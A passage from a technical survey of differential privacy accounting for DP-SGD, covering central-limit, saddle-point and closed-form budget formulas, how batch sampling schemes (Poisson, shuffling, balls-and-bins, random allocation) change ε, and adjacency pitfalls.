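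Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested smaller values of δ in *A Randomized Approach to Tight Privacy Accounting*. For 1,200 Gaussian steps with σ = 70, the strict upper bound from the FFT method became looser than the moments accountant's bound once δ was below about 10⁻¹⁰. The FFT estimate without the added error terms stayed very close to the exact curve, but it cannot serve as a privacy guarantee because it might be too low. Values this small occur in practice because δ should stay far below 1/n and some datasets now contain billions of records. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for example, is near the point where the two bounds crossed in this test.

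Wang and colleagues propose checking the estimate before using it. Their program draws many random values of the total privacy loss, uses them to test whether the estimated (ε, δ) holds, and runs the private algorithm only if the test succeeds. The test can wrongly accept an estimate that is too low, so they limit the probability of this error and include it in the final δ. An engineer can use the more accurate estimate and still state a formal guarantee, but there is a small chance that the private algorithm will not run.

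## Formulas that come close to the numerical answer

Several simple formulas that start from the privacy loss of a DP-SGD step come within a few percent of the lossless answer, while the composition theorems for (ε, δ) pairs give looser budgets.

### A central limit theorem for DP-SGD

The total privacy loss of a run is a sum of T losses, and a sum of many small independent terms is usually close to Gaussian. Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su turned this observation into a theorem about privacy in 2019, and Bu and colleagues applied it to DP-SGD with independently drawn batches. Let T grow and q shrink so that q√T stays fixed. The run then approaches μ-Gaussian differential privacy with

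μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

An attacker who sees every step does about as well as one who sees a single Gaussian answer with noise multiplier σ = 1/μ, so the exact Gaussian curve for that σ gives the budget.

The formula comes from the variance of the loss. In one step, the likelihood ratio is 1 + q(R − 1), where R is the ratio of two Gaussian densities. For small q, its logarithm is close to q(R − 1). R has a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the sum of the T losses has a variance of about μ². The mean of the sum is about μ²/2 when the record is in the data. A Gaussian with this mean and variance is exactly the loss distribution of one Gaussian step with σ = 1/μ.

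For q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, μ is 0.254, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the Gaussian curve gives ε ≈ 0.94, close to the lossless value of 0.95. Doubling q doubles μ, while doubling T multiplies it by only about 1.4. Once σ drops below 1, the exponential term makes μ grow quickly, and lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies μ by more than five.

### When the limit understates ε

Bu and colleagues applied the formula to networks trained on MNIST with q = 256/60,000. One network reached 97.0% accuracy after 45 epochs with σ = 0.7. For that network, at δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gave ε = 5.07 and the moments accountant gave ε = 7.10. They presented the smaller value as a stronger guarantee and suggested using the difference to train with less noise.

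A rough calculation puts the true ε of that run at about 5.6. Most of the drop from 7.10 to 5.07 is therefore real, but the last half unit is approximation error. Because the formula underestimates ε, the run does not satisfy (5.07, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. An engineer who picks σ by solving the formula for a target ε adds too little noise in such a case.

The error is much larger for the run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and 2,000 steps, where the Gaussian approximation gave 0.4 at δ = 10⁻⁷ and the true value is about 0.8. A record enters only two batches on average, so its total loss is not a sum of thousands of comparable contributions. The formula gives μ = 0.087 and a probability below 10⁻¹⁹ that the total loss exceeds 0.8. But the probability that a single step's loss exceeds 0.8 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This happens mostly when the record is in the batch and the noise pushes the output far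 in the direction of its gradient. Over 2,000 steps the probability adds up to about 7 × 10⁻⁷, so these rare steps determine ε at δ = 10⁻⁷.

The central limit theorem does not rule this out, because its error bound is around 0.01 at 10,000 steps, which is far larger than δ.

The approximation is still useful as a summary. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a μ from the central limit theorem "for interpretation only" and sets the noise with a numerical accountant that certifies an upper bound. (μ can also be a reporting format in its own right, as *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proposes.)

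### Correcting the bell curve

One way to improve the Gaussian approximation is to add correction terms. The largest corrects for skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. For small q, the loss of one sampled step has a skewness of roughly 0.8 at σ = 4 and 13 at σ = 0.8. Summing the loss over T steps divides the skewness by √T, which leaves 0.008 in the 10,000-step run and 0.3 in the 2,000-step run. This difference largely explains why the formula without corrections works only for the first run.

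*Edgeworth Accountant* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) corrects for skewness and higher terms with the Edgeworth expansion, a classical series. One version of the accountant estimates ε without a guarantee, and the other gives upper and lower bounds that hold for any finite number of steps T. The amount of computation does not depend on T when all steps are identical, and grows in proportion to T when they differ. The bounds are tight only when T is large or the expansion has many terms.

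### The saddle-point accountant

Alghamdi, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *The Saddle-Point Method in Differential Privacy*, also use a Gaussian, but they first move the distribution so that the far tail becomes its centre. Write K(t) for ln E[e^(tL)], where L is the total loss of the run. K(t) is t times the total Rényi divergence at order t + 1, so it is the same quantity that a Rényi accountant adds up. For a given ε, the simplest version of their accountant does the following:

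1. Find the t > 0 at which K′(t) = ε + 1/t + 1/(t + 1).
2. Return δ ≈ e^(K(t) − εt) / √(2π[t²(1 + t)²K″(t) + t² + (1 + t)²]).

Exponential tilting moves the distribution by multiplying the probability of each loss by e^(tL) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes large losses more likely. The mean of the tilted loss is K′(t), which the first step sets slightly above ε. The losses that determine δ are now near the mean, where a Gaussian approximation is accurate. Tilting also keeps the losses from different training steps independent, so the tilted total is still a sum of T independent terms.

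The original δ follows from the tilted loss L̃ by an exact identity:

δ(ε) = e^(K(t) − εt) · E[e^(−t(L̃ − ε)) · (1 − e^(ε − L̃))₊].

Rényi accounting follows from the same formula. The 2016 moments accountant replaces the average on the right with 1, and the sharper conversion replaces it with the maximum of the quantity being averaged. Both bounds are valid, but neither accounts for how seldom L̃ is near the point where that maximum occurs. The saddle-point accountant estimates the average itself.

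For the run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, setting ε = 0.95 gives t ≈ 15.9, K(t) ≈ 8.72 and K″(t) ≈ 0.067, and the formula then gives δ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. At the same ε, the sharper Rényi conversion uses the same moments but gives a δ of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at its best order, which is four times as large.

This estimate could be too low. To get a guarantee, Alghamdi and colleagues apply the Berry–Esseen theorem to the tilted loss. The theorem limits the error of a Gaussian approximation for a finite number of terms. With tilting, the small factor e^(K(t) − εt) multiplies this error too, and by a rough calculation the limit for this run falls from the 0.01 mentioned above to about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Adding that to δ raises ε by only about 0.005. The advantage of tilting grows as δ shrinks. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the error term for long runs is about nine orders of magnitude smaller than without tilting.

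The main test of the saddle-point accountant composes 3,000 sampled Gaussian steps with σ = 2 and q = 0.01. At moderate values of δ, its upper and lower bounds are close together and agree with the Fourier accountants of Gopi and colleagues and of Doroshenko and colleagues. At very small δ, the existing implementations of these Fourier accountants fail, the first below about 10⁻¹⁰ and the second below about 10⁻¹². Only the moments accountant and the saddle-point accountant traced the whole privacy curve.

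In a second test, Alghamdi and colleagues kept the same noise and sampling rate, fixed δ at 10⁻¹⁵, and varied the number of steps from 1,500 to 4,500. The saddle-point estimates of ε were all within 0.1% of the true value. Finding the true value at such a small δ required evaluating an integral numerically, which took 45 minutes on 64 processor cores, whereas the accountants ran in seconds on a laptop.

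*The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy* (Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, tested a harder setting, with σ = 0.65, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It found an error in ε below 1% for runs longer than one epoch. In the same test, the moments accountant overestimated the budget and the central limit formula underestimated it.

As in Rényi accounting, the computation time does not depend on the number of steps, and if the noise changes partway through training, the accountant adds the K(t) of each phase.

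The proven bounds are much looser than the estimates, especially for short runs. In a test with settings from a private image classifier, the estimate was still accurate at 100 steps, but the bounds became wide. K(t) also has to be finite, as in Rényi accounting, although a known probability of infinite loss can be added directly to δ.

Users should also check both directions of adjacency. Alghamdi and colleagues prove that removing a record gives a δ at least as large as adding one, so they compute only the removal case. But their proof covers one sampled step at ε ≥ 0, and composition also depends on negative ε, so the proof does not by itself show that removal still gives the larger δ after many steps. Running the formula again for the addition pair takes very little computation.

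### One line for the noise level

*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) replaces the usual search for σ with a formula. The formula applies when each of E epochs has M steps and every record is used in one randomly chosen step per epoch.

Their target is the accuracy of a membership inference attack, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, no attack on the trained model is correct with a probability above

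1/2 + (1/4)√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

The derivation uses the variance of the likelihood ratio, which for one Gaussian step is e^(1/σ²) − 1, as in the central limit formula. Because the attacker does not know which of the M steps in an epoch used the record, the ratio for the epoch is an average over M independent terms, and its variance is the single-step variance divided by M. Over several epochs, one plus the total variance is the product of one plus the variance for each epoch. A general inequality then converts the total variance into a limit on the attacker's accuracy.

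To hold the accuracy to at most (1 + λ)/2, for λ up to 1/2, one solves for the noise:

σ = 1/√(ln(1 + M((1 + 4λ²)^(1/E) − 1))).

For example, with 100 steps per epoch, 10 epochs and a 60% limit on the accuracy, λ is 0.2 and σ is about 1.05.

The formula takes about a microsecond to evaluate. At the precision Ertan and van Dijk needed, a single run of a numerical accountant for this kind of batch took 6.5 minutes to 7.1 hours. To measure how much more noise the formula requires than necessary, they also computed the exact attack accuracy for the dominating pair. In their main experiments, the exact calculation allowed 13% to 20% less noise, which raised the accuracy of the trained models by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

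λ is a limit on δ(0), the value of the privacy curve at ε = 0. It says little about ε at a small δ. A mechanism that disclosed a record outright one time in five would also keep attackers to 60%. DP-SGD does nothing of the kind, but anyone who has to state an ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ still needs an accountant.

The central limit theorem gives another one-line formula for this scheme, with μ = √((E/M)(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). This is the μ of Bu and colleagues with q = 1/M and T = EM. Ertan and van Dijk prove that the limit is correct but warn that σ values calculated from it are not guaranteed to hold for a finite run. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) addresses this problem by bounding the attacker's error rates directly.

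### An exact formula with a loose answer

The composition formula of Chourasia and colleagues contains no approximation at all. They derive it by treating the privacy curve and the Rényi divergences as Laplace transforms, a standard way of turning convolutions into products. Let δ_k(t) be the privacy curve after k steps that each satisfy (ε₀, δ₀). Then

δ_k(t) = δ₀ + (1 − δ₀)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · [e^ε₀ · δ_(k−1)(t − ε₀) + δ_(k−1)(t + ε₀)],

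starting from δ_0(t) = (1 − e^t)₊. This follows leaky randomized response one round at a time. Unless the round discloses the record outright, a true answer uses up ε₀ of the remaining allowance t, and a false answer gives ε₀ back. Each step can have its own pair, although the number of terms may then double with every step.

They illustrate the formula with steps that each satisfy (0.1, 10⁻⁸), under a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the total δ. The best value listed by the original theorem of Kairouz and colleagues jumps up and down as steps are added, while the new curve has no such gaps. For 50 such steps, the results work out as follows:

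| Method | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 5.0 |
| Advanced composition | 4.3 |
| Best value listed by the original optimal theorem | 3.4 |
| Exact formula for pairs | 3.26 |
| Exact Gaussian curve, if the steps are Gaussian | 0.63 |

The last row assumes Gaussian steps with σ ≈ 46, whose exact (ε, δ) curve passes through (0.1, 10⁻⁸). Fifty such steps have the same privacy loss distribution as one Gaussian step with σ ≈ 6.5, so a closed formula also gives their total privacy budget.

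Whether a method is analytic or numerical does not determine how tight it is. For Gaussian steps, every formula in this table that starts from a step's (ε, δ) pair is at least five times too high, including the one that is exact when only the pair is known. The central limit and saddle-point formulas avoid this error by starting from the step's privacy loss distribution. When Chourasia and colleagues give numerical accountants only the pair (0.1, 10⁻⁸), the accountants do no better than the exact formula.

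## How batches are drawn and what the accountant assumes

A lossless accountant is exact only for the sampling process it models. For DP-SGD that process is almost always Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently with probability q. Most training code instead shuffles the data at the start of each epoch and reads it in order, in batches of equal size. An engineer who trains this way and reports the accountant's ε is reporting the value for a run with Poisson sampling, not for the run that took place.

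### Coin flips on paper, shuffling in code

Poisson batches are awkward to implement. Their size changes from step to step, but Google's TPU chips accept only inputs of a fixed shape, and the JAX framework recompiles the computation whenever the shape changes. The examples in a batch can also come from anywhere in the dataset, so fetching them is slow when the data do not fit in memory.

Abadi and colleagues shuffled their data for efficiency but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Ponomareva and colleagues describe this mismatch as "common, though inaccurate". Opacus can draw real Poisson batches, and TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that its budgets assume them. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference in privacy between shuffling and Poisson sampling can be significant, though people elsewhere had mostly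 treated it as negligible.

### Why the losses of a shuffled epoch do not add

Convolution gives the distribution of a sum of independent losses. Under Poisson sampling, the chance that a record is in batch 100 is q, whatever the attacker saw in the first 99 steps. Shuffling puts each record in exactly one batch per epoch, so each step that shows no sign of the record makes it more likely to be in a later batch. An attacker who has all but ruled out the earlier batches is almost certain that the record is in the last one. A dominating pair for a step has to hold for every possible earlier output, so the pair for the last step must cover this case, in which sampling gives almost no extra privacy.

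Equal batch sizes cause another leak. Chua and colleagues demonstrate it on a dataset of numbers, each of which serves as its own gradient. Every record is −1 except the last, which is either +1 or a blank. They use zero-out adjacency because removing a record would make the batch sizes unequal. With b records per batch, a batch without the last record sums to −b. The batch that contains it sums to −b + 2 if the record is +1, and to −b + 1 if it is blank.

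That batch therefore stands out under both datasets. Once the attacker has found it, they only have to distinguish a sum from one that is 1 higher, through noise of standard deviation σ. This is equivalent to a single Gaussian step without sampling. Under Poisson sampling, the other records cannot reveal where the last record is, because their coin flips are independent of its own.

### How large the gap is

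Any set S of outputs gives a lower bound on δ, namely P(S) − e^ε · Q(S). Chua and colleagues took the outputs in which at least one of the T noisy sums exceeds a threshold, which have a simple formula under both datasets, and searched for the best threshold. They compared the result with Poisson sampling and with reading the data in a fixed order. In a fixed order each record is in one known batch per epoch, so a whole epoch amounts to one unsampled Gaussian step. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, they found:

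| Batches | ε |
|---|---|
| Poisson, lossless accountant | below 1.96 |
| Poisson, Rényi accountant | below 3.43 |
| Shuffled | above 10.994 |
| Fixed order | about 10.997 |

At this noise level, shuffling lowers ε by at most 0.003 compared with a fixed order. The Poisson value of ε = 1.96 would limit the probability ratio in the definition of differential privacy to about 7, but the shuffled run cannot guarantee a ratio below about 60,000. Reporting ε = 1.96 for the shuffled run would be false, and a better accountant could not change this, because 10.994 is a lower bound on that run's ε. The gap in δ is also wide. With σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, δ is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for Poisson batches and at least 0.226 for shuffled batches.

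A differential privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset, so a single counterexample disproves the claim. The proof uses an adversarially constructed dataset, and ordinary training data may well leak less.

With more noise, the ε for shuffled batches is less certain. At σ = 1.3, the lossless accountant gives an ε below 0.031 for Poisson batches, while the lower bound for shuffled batches is 0.26. Shuffling is never worse than a fixed order, which gives about 3.6 here, so the true ε for shuffled batches is between 0.26 and 3.6. Chua and colleagues conjecture that their example is the worst case. If so, it would supply the missing dominating pair. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) still lists tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem.

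Anyone who has already trained on shuffled data can report the fixed-order budget, which is valid but large. In the run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, each record would appear once in each of 100 epochs. One hundred Gaussian steps with σ = 4 are equivalent to one with σ = 0.4, which gives ε ≈ 13.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For Poisson batches, the lossless value is 0.95, and strong composition, which dates from 2010, gives 9.34. In this run, using a sampling assumption that matches the code therefore raises ε more than going back to strong composition would.

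Real data loaders can differ even further from what the accountant assumes. TensorFlow's shuffle function keeps a buffer of records, returns one at random and replaces it with the next record in the dataset. When the dataset is larger than the buffer, records near the start tend to be returned early. Chua and colleagues warn that such loaders may need separate analysis.

### Truncated Poisson sampling

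One remedy is to draw Poisson batches and pad or trim them to a fixed size. In *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) choose a maximum batch size B somewhat above the expected size. If Poisson sampling selects fewer than B examples, the software pads the batch with dummy examples of weight zero. If it selects more, the software keeps a random B of them.

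Padding has no effect on privacy, because the dummies contribute nothing to the gradient sum. Cutting does, because whether a record stays in an overfull batch depends on how many others are there, and the examples are no longer independent. The accounting treats an overfull batch as a rare failure. Unless one occurs, the run is identical to an ordinary Poisson run, so the probability of any event differs between the two by at most

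η = T · Pr[a batch has more than B examples].

Replacing the ordinary run with the truncated one in the inequality that defines differential privacy adds η to one side and e^ε · η to the other. The truncated run therefore satisfies the same ε, with δ increased by (1 + e^ε)η.

The batch size before truncation follows a binomial distribution, whose tail shrinks very fast, so a moderate margin above the expected size is enough. Chua and colleagues suggest setting aside a hundred-thousandth of δ for truncation. With a million examples, q = 0.001, 10,000 steps, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the expected batch size is 1,000, and a maximum of about 1,270 keeps the extra δ within that allowance. This adds about 27% more computation per step, most of it on dummy examples, and practically no noise. The relative margin is smaller for larger batches because fluctuations in batch size grow only with the square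 root of the expected size.

Software can draw truncated Poisson batches without random access to a huge dataset. It first goes through the examples and draws, for each one, the list of batches that example will join. It then groups the examples by batch number and pads or cuts each group to a fixed size. Google trained VaultGemma with truncated Poisson batches.

### Balls-and-bins sampling

Chua and colleagues also propose balls-and-bins sampling, which is much closer to shuffling. It assigns each example to one of an epoch's T batches at random, independently of the other examples. Existing shuffling code needs only a small change. After shuffling, it draws the batch sizes from the right binomial distributions and cuts the list into batches of those sizes.

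As in a shuffled epoch, every example appears exactly once, but the other examples no longer reveal where it went. The attacker has to tell T draws of pure noise from T draws with 1 added to a randomly chosen one. Chua and colleagues prove that these two distributions are a dominating pair and that some dataset attains it. With y₁, …, y_T for the draws, the privacy loss is

L = ln[(1/T) · Σ_t e^((2y_t − 1)/(2σ²))].

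Because the likelihood ratios are averaged inside the logarithm, an ordinary convolution cannot compute the distribution of L.

The program estimates δ(ε) by simulation. It draws many outputs with the record present, computes the privacy loss L for each, and averages (1 − e^(ε−L))₊. At δ = 10⁻⁶, nearly every draw contributes zero, so the program samples only from a region that contains every output with a loss above ε, then multiplies the average by the probability of that region. For long epochs, it draws only the y_t values at selected ranks and bounds the rest. The result is an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

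Balls-and-bins sampling is never less private than shuffling at the same σ. Whether it is more private than Poisson sampling depends on ε. Over one epoch of many steps, Poisson sampling leaves a record out about 37% of the time and puts it in two or more batches about 26% of the time. Repeated appearances produce the largest privacy losses, so Poisson sampling has a higher δ than balls-and-bins sampling once ε is large enough. For the same reason, even batching in a fixed order has a lower δ than Poisson sampling at large ε.

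Chua and colleagues tested the schemes on two advertising datasets, with 46 million and 16 million examples. The upper confidence bound on δ for balls-and-bins was below the Poisson δ except at δ values under 10⁻⁷, where the simulation was too imprecise to compare them. At noise multipliers of practical interest, models trained with shuffled, Poisson and balls-and-bins batches predicted about equally well. Without noise, models trained with Poisson batches did noticeably worse than the other two.

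### Random allocation

Random allocation extends balls-and-bins sampling to longer runs. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) defines it as assigning each example a set of k of the T steps, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the other examples' sets. Setting q = k/T makes it comparable to Poisson sampling. Batch sizes still vary a little, so implementations cap them.

Fixing the number of appearances removes some randomness, and one might expect that to weaken privacy. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, show why it usually does the opposite. When noise is low, the attacker can nearly see which steps used the record, and the privacy loss is approximately

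(number of appearances)/(2σ²) + Gaussian noise + ln(probability of that set of steps).

The first part dominates as σ shrinks. In a run with T = 176, k = 3 and σ = 0.56, each appearance adds about 1.6 to the loss. With Poisson sampling, a record appears three times on average, but about 8% of the time it appears six or more times, and these cases push up ε. With random allocation, it always appears three times. Poisson sampling does allow more possible sets of steps, but this affects only the last part of the loss, which does not grow as the noise falls.

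When noise is high, the privacy loss depends mainly on an example's average chance of appearing in each step. This is k/T in both schemes, so their budgets converge. Dong and Özgür prove that, among schemes in which each example's steps are drawn independently of other examples' and each example appears k times on average, random allocation is optimal in the limits of very low and very high noise. For noise levels in between, they rely on numerical comparisons.

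Those comparisons need an accountant. For given outputs, the likelihood ratio is an average over all sets of k steps, and for k = 10 and T = 1,000 there are about 10²³ such sets. Dong and Özgür avoid listing them. Let w_t be the likelihood ratio of step t alone, and F(t, r) the sum, over all ways to choose r steps from t onwards, of the product of their ratios. Step t is either left out or chosen, so

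F(t, r) = F(t + 1, r) + w_t · F(t + 1, r − 1).

Filling in this table takes about Tk operations. The simulation first uses a quick upper bound on the loss, k · ln of the average w_t, to discard almost all the simulated outputs whose loss cannot exceed ε. It then estimates δ as it does for balls-and-bins, and a modified version of the checking procedure of Wang and colleagues turns the estimate into a formal guarantee.

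The PLD accountant that Feldman and Shenfeld published in February 2026 needs no simulation. From the loss distribution of one step, it computes a distribution that dominates the whole allocation. For k above 1, it bounds the scheme by composing k allocations that each use the record once, which loses some accuracy. Dong and Özgür computed the smallest σ that each method allows for more than 60 training configurations from earlier work, including these:

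| ε | δ | T | k | Poisson, lossless | Allocation, Rényi | Allocation, PLD | Allocation, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 781 | 10 | 0.855 | 1.22 | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 10 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 100 | 3.12 | 4.42 | 3.23 | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 250 | 51 | 26.4 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 26.5 |

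In the low-noise run with T = 176, random allocation needs 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling, the largest saving found. At high noise, the simulated values are within 1% of the Poisson values, and the small excess comes from the simulation's safety margin. Earlier work found that the choice of scheme hardly affects accuracy at equal noise, so any reduction in σ is a net gain.

A looser accountant can hide this gain completely. Under Rényi accounting, random allocation looks much worse than Poisson sampling in every row. Under the PLD accountant, it has an advantage at low noise but needs more noise than Poisson sampling in over half of the configurations, by up to 20.5%. However, according to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, the paper that introduced this accountant showed slightly better guarantees for random allocation than for Poisson sampling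 in nearly all regimes with Gaussian noise. Dong and Özgür tested the accountant's code as it stood in March. Their simulation, which does not rely on that code, supports random allocation, but it took between 12 minutes and 12 hours per configuration on 16 to 32 processor cores.

### A floor under the noise

Better sampling cannot make up for arbitrarily small noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that one shuffled epoch of M steps offers little protection when

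σ < 1/√(2 ln M).

Their attacker sees the noisy sum from every step and knows the size of each batch and the sum of all clipped gradients in it except the record's. Subtracting the known sum from the noisy one leaves only noise, except in the step that used the record, where the record's clipped gradient also remains. The worst case is a gradient with the maximum length that clipping allows.

The attack looks only at the largest of the M remainders. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the record shifts one remainder by 1/σ, and the attacker answers "present" if the largest remainder exceeds 1/σ. When the record is present, the remainder from its own step exceeds this threshold half the time. When it is absent, all M remainders are pure noise, and the largest rarely exceeds √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is larger than √(2 ln M), the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/√(4π ln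 M), or about 9% for 10,000 steps. An attacker who starts with even odds is then right at least 72% of the time.

For Poisson sampling at q = 1/M, the threshold for σ is the same, but the record is left out of the whole epoch with probability about 1/e, so the attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks by up to that fraction. The guaranteed success rate for 10,000 steps drops to about 64%. The result also covers balls-and-bins sampling, which gives the same pair of distributions as the attack on shuffled batches.

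The floor falls very slowly as datasets grow. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion image–text pairs. Noise above the floor is necessary but does not guarantee a small ε. For 10,000 steps the floor is 0.23, and the shuffled run with σ = 0.5, more than twice the floor, has an ε of almost 11.

The theorem is weak when stated in terms of ε, since it only shows that ε is at least about 1. Numerical lower bounds on ε at the floor are much larger. Ertan and van Dijk used an accountant from Chua and colleagues to compute them for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. With shuffled batches of 128 and σ ≈ 0.29, they showed that ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25.

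They also argue that even this much noise badly damages accuracy. After 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches, their network reached:

| Batch size | σ at the floor | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

These losses are less fundamental than the theorem, which concerns only σ and the attacker. Most of the training settings were tuned without noise, and the losses shrink as batches grow, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Ertan and van Dijk accept that the limit comes from the assumed attacker, not from DP-SGD itself. The standard accountants assume the same kind of attacker.

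### How much noise is enough

*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* gives a closed-form guarantee for one epoch of M steps in which each record appears once. It bounds δ at ε = 0 and applies only if σ is at least √(3/ln M). At σ = 1, about 1.14 million steps are enough for δ = 0.01, which limits an attacker who starts with even odds to 50.5% accuracy. A tighter constant reduces this to 430,000 steps.

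Even that is far more than necessary. For long epochs, the exact δ at ε = 0 is close to

√((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(2π(M − 1))),

which falls to 0.01 at roughly 2,700 steps when σ = 1. The excess comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, whose error term is many times larger than the quantity it is meant to bound. In this guarantee the error also adds up from epoch to epoch. Keeping the total δ near 0.01 over 100 epochs would take about 11 billion steps in each. The true growth is probably with the square root of the number of epochs, as for Poisson sampling, but so far the proof covers only the limit of infinitely many steps.

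For an epoch of 10,000 steps, the impossibility result covers σ below 0.23, and the closed-form guarantee cannot apply below 0.57. Between those values, an engineer needs a numerical accountant written for the way the code draws its batches.

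## Cases where Rényi bounds do better than the lossless method

When batches have a fixed size, a Rényi accountant can start from a different pair of distributions than a lossless one, and its bound is sometimes smaller. The Rényi calculation also remains valid when an engineer changes the noise during training in response to earlier results, but the usual lossless calculation does not.

### The worst case can change after one step

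A dominating pair must also cover negative values of ε. Lebeda and colleagues give an example of how a pair that is the worst case only for ε ≥ 0 can fail. Their mechanism samples each record with probability 1/2, then reports whether the sample contains a 1. The report is correct with probability 3/4. If one record is 1 and the rest are 0, the mechanism answers "yes" with probability 1/2 when that record is in the data and 1/4 when it is removed.

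For a single round, removing the record gives a δ at least as large as adding it, whatever ε ≥ 0 one picks. After two rounds, the larger δ depends on ε:

| ε | δ for removing the record | δ for adding the record |
|---|---|---|
| ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

Removal is the worse direction for a single round, but an accountant that composed only removal would understate δ at ε = 0.29. A large positive loss in the first round leaves a negative ε for the second, and removal is no longer the worse direction at negative ε.

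Accountants avoid this error under add-or-remove adjacency if they compose both directions and take the larger δ, as Google's library does. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that removal is always the worse direction for Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling, and they found no counterexample in a search over a wide range of settings.

### Fixed-size batches and replaced records

Some training code draws a fresh random batch of exactly b of the n examples at each step, so q = b/n. Birrell, Ebrahimi and Behnia (2024), in *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches*, point out that this keeps memory use constant. It also changes the privacy calculation, because a record that enters a batch replaces another. If the record's gradient points in the opposite direction to all the others, the clipped sum moves by 2C instead of C.

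Under add-or-remove adjacency, fixed-size batches need exactly twice the noise of Poisson batches for the same guarantee. Using a Poisson accountant for fixed-size batches can therefore seriously understate ε. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Lebeda and colleagues calculate an ε of 0.96 for Poisson batches and 15.26 for fixed-size ones.

Replacement is a more natural adjacency rule here because both datasets have n records and the same q. For one step, the worst case is a record that opposes all the others under D and agrees with them under D′. The largest δ comes from comparing D with D′ when ε ≥ 0, and D′ with D when ε < 0.

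Over several steps, these two directions can mix under replacement adjacency, because both datasets contain some version of the record, and its gradient may oppose the others under D at one step and under D′ at the next. Under add-or-remove adjacency, the extra record belongs to the same dataset at every step. Lebeda and colleagues give an example of mixing with Laplace noise, two records, batches of one and two steps. The record can oppose the other one under D twice, under D′ twice, or once under each. Each case gives the largest δ over some range of ε, so composing the two directions separately is not enough. For T steps there are T + 1 such cases, and nobody has proved that the worst dataset is among them.

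Poisson sampling avoids the problem even under replacement, because the same pair of datasets is the worst case at every ε. In this pair, one record has gradient +1 under D and −1 under D′, and all other gradients are 0. Koskela and colleagues had treated the two sampling schemes as having identical privacy curves under replacement, but Lebeda and colleagues show that the curves differ.

### What the combined pair costs

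A lossless accountant can still produce a valid bound for fixed-size batches. It takes the one-step δ from the first direction for ε ≥ 0 and from the second for ε < 0, and joins the two curves at ε = 0. The result is the privacy curve of a dominating pair, so the usual convolution applies. But this pair combines the worst parts of both directions, because it allows a step to occasionally have either a large positive loss or a large negative one, while each direction on its own allows only one of these.

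The excess is easiest to measure when T is large and q is small, with Tq² approaching a fixed value ν. Let R be the likelihood ratio between two Gaussians whose means are 2/σ standard deviations apart. In the first direction, the loss of a step is again close to q(R − 1), so the total variance is

ν · E[(R − 1)²] = ν(e^(4/σ²) − 1).

R is usually a little below 1 and sometimes far above it. The combined pair keeps the part with R above 1 and adds its mirror image, so the total variance becomes

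μ² = 2ν · E[(R − 1)₊²] = 2ν(e^(4/σ²)Φ(3/σ) + 3Φ(−1/σ) − 2).

For σ = 2, the first expression is 1.72ν and the second is 2.92ν. The lossless accountant treats the run as if its privacy loss had a variance of 2.92ν, although the only known worst-case dataset for ε ≥ 0 gives 1.72ν.

### A worst pair for one order at a time

A Rényi accountant reports a budget from a single order α, so its pair only has to be the worst case at that order. Bok uses this to find a better bound. Three gradients matter in a step: the record's gradients under D and D′, and the gradient of the example that replaces the record when it is not drawn. Clipping limits each to length C, so no two are more than 2C apart.

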